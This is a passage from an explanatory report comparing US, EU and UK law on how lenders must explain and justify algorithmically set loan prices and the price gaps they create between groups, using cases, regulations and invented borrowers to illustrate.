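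The CFPB has the stronger argument if courts look mainly at the statute's words. In its 2015 *Inclusive Communities* decision, which upheld disparate-impact claims in housing, the Supreme Court asked whether a law's text refers to the consequences of actions. The history that critics cite still matters, because the Court also relied on the fact that Congress had amended the housing law knowing how courts read it. Since a 2024 ruling, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so they can reject either the CFPB's new reading or its old one.

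The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington in May 2026 to have the rule canceled. Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored Upstart, is among its lawyers. The suit alleges that the CFPB misread ECOA, produced an inadequate cost-benefit analysis and skipped a required review with small businesses. It also challenges the acting director's authority to issue the rule. The CFPB had allowed 32 days for comments and received more than 60,000, but adopted the proposal almost unchanged. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Opponents have also sued in federal court in Massachusetts, but neither suit kept the rule from taking effect.

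A win for the plaintiffs might not help people who borrow in the meantime, because ECOA protects a lender that follows a CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A cautious lender still has reasons to check its prices, since the rule does not bind state courts and a later CFPB could bring back the old test.

The 2026 rule also makes some fairness corrections harder. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, for-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who can join a special purpose credit programme. If they use criteria such as age or religion, they must show that each participant would not have got the loan without the programme. Showing that the person would have paid a higher rate is no longer enough, so a programme whose only purpose is to give a disadvantaged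 group cheaper loans no longer qualifies.

### The Fair Housing Act and state law

Lenders still face federal disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act over mortgages and other loans secured by a home or used to improve one. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on these claims, but it cannot undo the *Inclusive Communities* decision.

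To win such a case, the borrower has to show a gap in average rates and also identify the policy that caused it, such as a rule that sets margins by price sensitivity. The lender can then defend the policy by showing that it serves a valid interest, and the borrower can reply that another policy would serve that interest with a smaller gap. The earlier cost estimates are relevant to this reply. In the invented example, closing half the gap between two equally risky groups cost the lender 1.2% of its expected profit.

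The Fair Housing Act does not cover age or marital status, although mortgage data can reveal both with some accuracy. A lender whose neutral pricing rule burdens a group can therefore face very different legal claims depending on the loan and the group.

| Group that pays more | Personal, car or card loan | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | State law, where it allows such claims | Fair Housing Act and state law |
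| Women | State law, where it allows such claims | Fair Housing Act and state law |
| Older borrowers | State law, where it covers age | State law, where it covers age |

Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, according to NCLC, which rates the laws in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the strongest. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may violate state law, and Maryland strengthened its housing law in May 2026. Because state laws differ, two borrowers from the same online lender may have different rights.

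Massachusetts applied this approach to a lending model in a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, an online lender that refinances student loans, which the state's attorney general announced in July 2025. Earnest's model had used the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on federal loans. The attorney general alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or to get worse terms. The state also objected that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects, had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and had sent notices with inaccurate reasons. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to test its models and put formal controls on them.

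The cohort default rate is calculated for a whole college, so a graduate with a good income and a clean record could lose points because of what former classmates had done. Lenders can argue that the rate predicts repayment, but Earnest settled, so no court weighed that defence against the harm. The attorney general relied partly on ECOA, and the new federal rule undermines that part of the case, but the state's consumer protection law remains available.

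Colorado took a broader approach with a 2024 law on AI systems that make important decisions, including those on lending. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by such systems, assess their impact every year, explain unfavourable decisions and let people appeal. After companies objected, legislators moved its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they appear to have replaced it with a narrower law due to start on 1 January 2027. The replacement drops the general duty to prevent discrimination, so it would add little to what lenders must justify. Lenders would have more to disclose, because the new law requires companies to tell people when automated systems affect decisions about them and to explain unfavourable results. It also requires companies to let people correct errors.

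### What bank examiners ask for

Bank examiners, unlike applicants, can look inside a pricing model. In April 2026, the three federal banking agencies (the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) replaced their 2011 guidance on managing models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, describes sound ways to develop, test, monitor and control models, including those a bank buys. It defines a model as any complex method that uses statistical theory to turn data into estimates, so it includes a logistic scorecard and a gradient-boosted model that predicts default.

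The agencies state that the guidance contains no enforceable standards, that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, and that it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance. These changes do not relax Regulation B. An examiner who finds that a bank gives applicants false reasons for refusals can still act on that breach of law, whether or not the bank followed the guidance.

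The April guidance excludes generative AI and agents, which the OCC addressed in November in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The framework concerns ordinary AI systems. Its title follows an October executive order that renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in federal policy. The framework covers credit decisions, but the OCC notes that the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so examiners would judge a gradient-boosted pricing model mainly by the April guidance. The November framework is more relevant to a language model that writes explanations of rates or an agent that negotiates them.

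The framework sets no enforceable standards either. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to measure themselves against it. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes the framework's main points on applicants' data and compliance in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

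- **Privacy:** Examiners may consider whether a bank collects only the data it needs, how long it keeps them, who can see them, whether customers have consented and what suppliers do with them. The bank may review these points for each use of AI, and again when the model, supplier, data or purpose changes.
- **Data created by the system:** A bank may also need to control prompts, outputs, logs and synthetic records.
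- **Compliance:** AI does not change a bank's legal duties, but its complexity and opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach.

The framework's privacy points match several of the risks described earlier, including the theft of old applications that Capital One had kept. But the framework only suggests that banks consider these points, and it does not cover online lenders that are not banks.

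Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the OCC's framework does too little for borrowers. *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports the group's complaint that the OCC ignores the risk of a model refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group also argues that the framework leaves out bank boards' responsibility and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

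Morrison Foerster's account supports only part of this criticism. It describes a governance section under which boards and senior managers may name the people accountable for AI, so the framework does not ignore boards, though it requires nothing of them. The charge of inconsistency is stronger, because the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk and does not require banks to set a separate limit for it, yet the governance section suggests that boards may set one.

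In a submission to Democrats on a House committee, Better Markets (2026) also asked regulators to enforce the duty to give specific reasons and to reject complexity as an excuse. It wants Congress to write disparate impact into law, because models discriminate largely through neutral proxies. It also wants regulators to extend their model guidance to generative AI and agents.

Supporters of lighter rules argue that heavy supervision delays models that would help borrowers. FinRegLab (2026) lists fewer mistaken refusals and better pricing among the possible benefits of machine learning in lending. The American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance because it makes room for responsible innovation. A commentary in American Banker agrees that the 2011 guidance, written for conventional statistical models, fitted language models badly and slowed careful use of them, but warns that the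 agencies removed it without replacing it. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes a middle position, arguing that examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely.

The case for lighter rules is stronger for generative AI, which changes quickly, than for pricing models. Banks have used statistical credit models for decades, and examiners know how to test whether predicted defaults match real ones. A lender also loses money when it misjudges risk, so it has its own reason to fix that error, but not to fix a profitable margin that falls more heavily on one group.

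Better Markets has also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. The explanation would help borrowers like B only if Congress or the CFPB widened the definition of adverse action to include a high rate that the borrower accepts. An audit could help them without that change if the auditor saw both the risk estimate and the margin behind each rate.

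## What must a lender in the European Union or the United Kingdom explain and justify?

An EU lender must tell applicants when software has personalised their rate. It must also explain its credit assessment to anyone who asks, including borrowers who accept an expensive loan. A UK lender does not have to tell applicants that their rate is personalised, but it must be able to show its regulator that each group of customers gets fair value. Neither system clearly entitles a borrower to learn the lender's margin. In both, an unintended price gap between groups can be discrimination if the lender cannot justify it, unlike under the main US federal credit regulation.

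### A notice that software set the price

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) governs consumer loans agreed since 20 November 2026. Article 13 requires lenders to tell consumers clearly when they have used automated processing of personal data to personalise an offer. The standard form that consumers receive before signing must also say so if the price was personalised this way. This statement appears after the page that shows the rate and total cost, and countries may waive it for loans under €200 and a few other small or cheap loans.

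The applicant in the small rate model, who pays 10.61%, would therefore learn that software personalised the rate. So would an applicant who pays 6.02%, because the notice depends on how the lender set the price, not on how high it is. A and B would get the same notice, although B pays 1.18 percentage points more at the same risk. The lender need not say which data it used, what it predicted or what other people pay.

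The EU notice applies even when a lender personalises only the margin, whereas a US lender sends its pricing notice only if it relied on a credit report. The EU notice may help B more than a list of risk factors would, because B pays extra for not shopping around, and knowing that the price is personalised gives B a reason to get another quote.

Article 13 seems to cover loans priced in bands, even though everyone in a band pays the same rate, because the lender's software uses personal data to put each applicant in a band. A rate that depends only on the size and length of the loan would fall outside it.

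### The right to an explanation of the credit assessment

When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether an applicant can repay, Article 18 lets the applicant ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant can also state their view and request a review of the assessment and the credit decision.

This right applies whether or not the lender refuses the loan, and whether or not a member of staff made the final decision. A borrower who accepts a loan at 10.61% can therefore use it, while the same borrower in the United States would usually get no specific reasons.

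It is less clear whether the explanation has to cover the rate. Article 18 mentions the assessment and the decision to lend, but not the price. The borrower could argue that where the probability of default feeds into the rate, an explanation of the assessment's effects has to include its effect on the rate. The lender could reply that the only decision in question is whether to lend. B gains little from either reading, because A and B are equally creditworthy and would get much the same explanation.

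Article 31 of the directive also requires countries to take measures against excessive rates and charges. *What will the new Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit bring to consumers?* (2023), a note on a consumer-law blog, calls this the most controversial provision in the negotiations and says the compromise is vague enough to allow anything from usury laws to fixed caps. A cap may protect someone charged 40%, but it would have to be very low to affect B's rate of 9.35%.

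Mortgages fall under a separate 2014 directive. It requires a lender that refuses an application to say whether the decision was automated, but it does not require an equivalent notice when a price is personalised.

### Which countries have passed the rules

The EU directive takes effect through national laws, which countries should have passed by 20 November 2025. *Mapping EU Legislation* (2026), a tracker from the compliance firm Vixio, lists six that had fully done so by 20 February 2026: Denmark, Finland, France, Hungary, Italy and Slovakia. The European Commission had sent warning letters to 23 of the 27 members in January. The Cyprus News Agency's list of the 23 includes France and Finland, so the Commission did not yet accept that their laws were complete.

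On 1 October 2026 the Commission gave 16 countries, including Portugal, Spain and Cyprus, two more months, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros* (2026). This was the last formal step before the Commission can take a country to court, and the deadline passed at the start of December. *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a release by the Austrian retail association Handelsverband, reports that Austria, where Vixio had found no progress in February, had a new consumer credit act ready for 20 November.

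The delay matters to borrowers because, as the Court of Justice ruled in *Faccini Dori* (1994), a consumer cannot enforce a directive against a trader if the country has not turned it into national law. An applicant in a late country may therefore have no enforceable right to the Article 13 notice, although national courts must still read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

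### The SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR applies without national legislation and also covers mortgages. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A firm may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under Article 15, anyone subject to such a decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

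In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on these articles in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau (C-634/21). A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had taken the decision.

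The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would get no explanation. The bureau would not owe one because it had decided nothing, and the bank would not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

The ruling fits a lender that sets rates by bands of bureau scores, since the score then largely determines the price. It is harder to apply to a lender whose own model combines the score with hundreds of other attributes, because the bureau's contribution might be small, even though the lender may be making an automated decision of its own.

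### Is a high rate a significant decision?

The SCHUFA case concerned a refusal, and the Court has not said whether a high price can also have a significant effect. In 2018, Europe's data protection authorities adopted guidelines under which personalised prices can have such an effect, but their example is a price so high that it effectively shuts someone out. A rate of 40% might meet that standard for a person on a low income, but B's extra 1.18 points probably would not.

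Borrowers can cite the Court's next case, in which a customer was refused a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. That refusal was serious enough for the rules on automated decisions to apply, and B overpays by about as much on the invented loan, $118 a year. But B still got a loan, so a court could reasonably treat the two cases differently.

Even if Article 22 does not apply, Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of their personal data, usually free and within a month. The Court held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, so a lender's estimate of a borrower's probability of default should be personal data too. By the same reasoning, B could ask for the lender's estimate of B's sensitivity to price, though nobody seems to have tested this in court.

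### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment and trade secrets

A phone company relied on an automated credit check of a customer by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result, and the dispute over what it had to disclose led to a Court of Justice ruling in February 2025 (C-203/22).

The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that a firm might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the applicant in the small rate model how much their rate would have fallen if they had used less of their card limits.

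Such a statement can reveal the model's exact weight on card use, which a lender may regard as a trade secret. The Court ruled that the firm must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the person's and decides how much the firm must disclose. A country may not decide in advance that trade secrets always take priority, as Austrian law had more or less done.

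If Article 22 covers a personalised price, this judgment gives B the best way to find out how the price was set. The procedure actually applied to B's data included the bid-response function, so an explanation that mentioned only default risk would be incomplete. The lender would have to tell B that applying through a comparison website would probably have produced a lower rate.

The German case then returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which reportedly ruled in November 2025 that SCHUFA had to explain the score in more detail. SCHUFA had by then announced a simpler score for 2026, built from twelve published criteria. This suggests that a duty to explain can lead a firm to adopt a more readable model, though SCHUFA may also have had commercial reasons.

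The Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of the package that also amended the AI Act. Under the proposal, a lender could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead of software. Firms could also refuse access requests made for purposes unrelated to data protection, which might affect borrowers who want evidence for a dispute over price. The AI part of the package became law in July 2026, but the GDPR part still appears to be under negotiation.

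### Does the AI Act cover a pricing model?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, which under Annex III include AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or establishes their credit score, unless it is used to detect fraud. Developers of such systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Lenders that use them must monitor them, tell applicants about them and assess their likely effects on fundamental rights before first use. A bank that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

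The credit entry does not mention prices. The next entry, on life and health insurance, covers both risk assessment and pricing. In May 2026 the European Commission took a position on this difference in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

| AI system | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| A model that scores applicants for consumer loans or mortgages | Yes |
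| One integrated system that scores applicants and sets their rates | Yes |
| A separate pricing system that uses the score | No |
| A separate tool that simulates how customers would respond to other prices | Generally no |
| A model that scores applicants only for travel or leisure loans | No |
| A model that prices life insurance, including cover that repays a loan if the borrower dies | Yes |

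Pure pricing models arguably fall outside Annex III because its list is exhaustive and includes pricing for insurance but not for credit. A bid-response function also does not measure creditworthiness in the draft's sense of a person's ability and willingness to meet their obligations.

The argument for including loan pricing systems rests on the law's purpose. Lawmakers listed credit scoring because it affects access to financial resources and can discriminate, and a price can do both. Excluding pricing would also be odd because it would treat similar calculations differently. The draft's examples of high-risk systems include one that predicts a group's medical costs, then adds expenses and a profit margin to set an insurance premium. A lender does almost the same calculation when it adds funding costs and a margin to expected losses. The strictest rules could therefore cover the premium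 on a borrower's loan insurance but not the interest on the loan itself.

Lenders may find the boundary between pricing a loan and evaluating creditworthiness hard to draw in practice. Suppose a lender trains one model to predict a break-even rate directly from an applicant's attributes, without producing a score. Anyone who knows the lender's costs can convert that rate back into a probability of default, so the model evaluates creditworthiness whatever the lender calls it. If the lender splits the work between two linked models, the Commission would assess them as a whole when their joint outputs materially influence a decision, so that developers cannot escape the rules by dividing a system up.

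These passages are hard to reconcile because nearly every risk-based pricing model uses a score. The most workable reading is that a pricing model is high-risk if it runs in the same process as the credit assessment, as when an online lender returns an approval and a rate within seconds. It would not be high-risk if the lender scored applicants first and set margins separately. The margin might still get little scrutiny, since the draft limits compliance checks to the high-risk purpose when a score serves several purposes.

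The draft does not bind courts, but Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, expects regulators to use it as a starting point. The vendor also reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. None seems to have appeared by early December.

### The later date, and the right to an explanation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for the systems in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). The duty to tell customers that they are dealing with a chatbot still started in August 2026.

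A system already in use on the new date is exempt from the act until its design changes significantly. It is uncertain whether refitting the same model to newer loans would count as a significant change. If it does not, a lender could keep refitting a model from 2027 for years while it remains exempt.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If a personalised rate counted as such a decision, its main elements would presumably include the margin. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it may add little for consumers who can use Article 18 of the credit directive. The right could matter more for mortgages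 and sole traders.

Article 86 lies outside the chapter that the 2026 regulation postponed, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it refers to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027. A lender can therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 before then.

One change that helps with checks for discrimination took effect sooner. Previously, only developers of high-risk systems had this permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The 2026 regulation extends it to lenders that use such systems and to developers and users of other AI. The use must be strictly necessary, and the same safeguards apply. A lender could now use sensitive data to test a pricing model that falls outside Annex III.

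The Commission has also published a method for EU-funded researchers to assess AI's effects on rights. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right and rules out averaging across rights. A lender that followed it could not offset a serious risk of discrimination with a low risk to privacy.

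### What bank supervisors ask about prices

Banks already have to justify their prices to supervisors, mostly in terms of cost and risk. In its 2020 guidelines on loan origination, the European Banking Authority expects a bank's pricing to reflect its costs of capital, funding, administration and credit risk, as well as market conditions. It also expects banks to understand their automated credit models and to look for bias in them.

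The pricing guidelines mainly protect the bank. A bank should report and justify material loans priced below cost, because such loans can make it fail. The guidelines set no comparable test for margins that are too high. The supervisor would want to know why a lender charged 5% on a loan with a break-even rate of 6.33%, but might have no reason to ask about B's 9.35%.

### EU discrimination law and loan prices

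A 2000 EU directive bars discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in services offered to the public, including loans, and a 2004 directive does the same for sex. Both cover direct discrimination and indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A lender can justify such a practice by showing that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once a borrower presents facts that suggest discrimination, the lender has to prove that there was none.

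This resembles the disparate-impact test that US regulators have dropped from their main credit regulation. Charging more for a higher probability of default should usually pass, because covering expected losses is a legitimate aim. Margins are harder to defend. If a lender sets margins by price sensitivity and women therefore pay more than men at the same risk, it has to argue that the extra profit is a legitimate aim and that it could not have earned it in a less harmful way. A lender that could halve the gap by giving up about 1% of its profit would struggle to show that it had no less harmful option.

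The Court of Justice's 2015 judgment in *CHEZ* bears on prices set by neighbourhood. A Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, too high for residents to read, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained, and the Court held that the directive protected her too, because she suffered the same disadvantage. A white borrower who paid more because of a postcode surcharge on a mainly minority district might be able to bring a similar claim.

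An EU lender cannot justify using sex directly in pricing by showing that it makes predictions more accurate. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums where statistics supported it. The same directive applies to credit. If a lender's model overestimated women's default risk, as Coots and colleagues found at a US platform, an EU lender could not correct the error by adding sex to the pricing formula. It would have to correct it another way or risk a claim for the overcharge.

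No EU directive bars discrimination by age, religion, disability or sexual orientation in services generally. Article 6 of the new credit directive partly fills this gap by barring discrimination on any ground in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including these four, in the conditions for being granted credit. Countries may allow different conditions if objective criteria justify them. A lender could argue that Article 6 doesn't cover interest rates because a rate is a term of the loan, not a condition for getting one. An applicant could answer that nobody gets the loan without agreeing to the rate.

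National law can go further. In 2018 Finland's anti-discrimination tribunal ruled against a credit company, Svea Ekonomi, that had refused a man credit for an online purchase. Its scoring system used sex, age, native language and place of residence, and he would have been approved if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal banned the practice, with a conditional fine of €100,000. The case concerned approval, but a lender that used the same score to set rates would have charged people more because of the same characteristics.

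### The UK's fair-value rule

The new EU credit directive and the AI Act do not apply to lending in the UK. British lenders must show a representative annual rate in most advertisements that give a price, and they must expect at least 51% of the resulting borrowers to get that rate or a better one. The rest can pay more, and no credit rule requires the lender to tell them why. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit bureau's information must tell them so and name the bureau but, unlike a US lender, need not give reasons.

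The Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced in July 2023, requires lenders to ensure that the price of a loan is reasonable compared with its benefits. They must review this regularly and keep the evidence. Lenders can still charge more for higher risk, but if they charge groups of customers different prices, they must consider whether each group gets fair value.

This applies to the gap between A's and B's rates more directly than anything in US or EU credit law. Costs and expected defaults account for 6.33 percentage points of each rate, so the lender would have to justify margins of 1.84 points for people like A and 3.02 for people like B. But the FCA sets no maximum margin, and firms may compare their prices with the market. Phillips found in 2012 that British lenders advertised the same loan at rates from 6.8% to 20.9%. In that market, B's rate of 9.35%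 would have looked like good value.

Since January 2022 the FCA has barred home and motor insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones. No such rule covers personal loans, although a lender that charges B more because B has been a customer for twenty years also relies on customers' reluctance to switch. In 2021 the FCA banned commissions that let car dealers earn more by raising the customer's interest rate. Dealers had this kind of incentive at the lender Amaral and colleagues studied.

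Borrowers cannot sue a lender for breaching the Consumer Duty, but they can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service or ask a court to find the credit relationship unfair. In August 2025 the Supreme Court found the relationship unfair for a car buyer named Johnson, whose lender had paid the dealer an undisclosed commission equal to 55% of the total charge for credit. When a borrower alleges an unfair relationship, the lender must prove that the relationship was fair. This may help borrowers who were overcharged but cannot show discrimination.

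### The Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010 bars direct and indirect discrimination in services. It defines indirect discrimination much as EU law does, and a lender can defend a practice as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The characteristics it protects include race, sex, disability, religion and sexual orientation. Its rules on services do not cover marital status, and they let financial firms use age if any assessment of risk by age relies on relevant information from a reasonable source.

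Under the Supreme Court's 2017 decision in *Essop*, a borrower could use the Equality Act to challenge an opaque pricing model without working out which attribute produced the gap between groups. In that case, ethnic minority candidates had passed a Home Office promotion test at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the cause, but did have to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered it themselves.

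The lender would then have to justify the model. British courts have held in employment cases that saving money alone cannot justify discrimination. If they applied this principle to lending, making more profit from people who do not shop around might not justify a higher price, but covering the cost of default would. There seems to be no reported judgment on an algorithmic loan price, partly because borrowers rarely know what others pay. Lenders other than mortgage lenders also seldom hold the ethnicity data that would reveal a price gap between groups.

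### Automated decisions after the 2025 data act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK GDPR's rule on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. A lender no longer needs to rely on a contract, a law or explicit consent to make a significant decision by software alone. Similar restrictions still apply to decisions that use special category data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

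| | EU | UK since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When a lender may take a significant decision by software alone | Only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | Generally, unless it uses special category data |
| What the person can ask for | Human intervention, a chance to give their view and to contest the decision | The same, and the lender must also provide information about the decision |
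| A credit bureau's score | A decision in itself if the lender draws strongly on it | Less clear, as the *SCHUFA* ruling does not bind UK courts |

Under the UK provisions, a decision is automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. A member of staff who approves every rate the software suggests would probably not count as meaningfully involved. As in the EU, the safeguards apply only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, so a UK borrower also has to show that a high rate has such an effect.

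### The FCA's review of AI in retail finance

The FCA has said that it will rely on existing rules for AI, including the Consumer Duty, rather than write special ones. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this approach as waiting to see what goes wrong. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI. For pricing models, the most useful guidance would explain what evidence shows that a group charged higher margins still gets fair value.

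Also in January, the FCA launched a review of how AI could change retail financial services over the longer term, led by Sheldon Mills, one of its senior executives. The review covers AI agents that act for consumers. Such agents could affect loan prices more than a disclosure rule would. If an agent collected quotes for B and switched whenever a rival was cheaper, B would respond to prices as A does, and the lender's most profitable rate for B would fall from 9.35% to 8.17%. Lenders could more easily identify borrowers without such an agent as people who do not shop around, and could charge them more.
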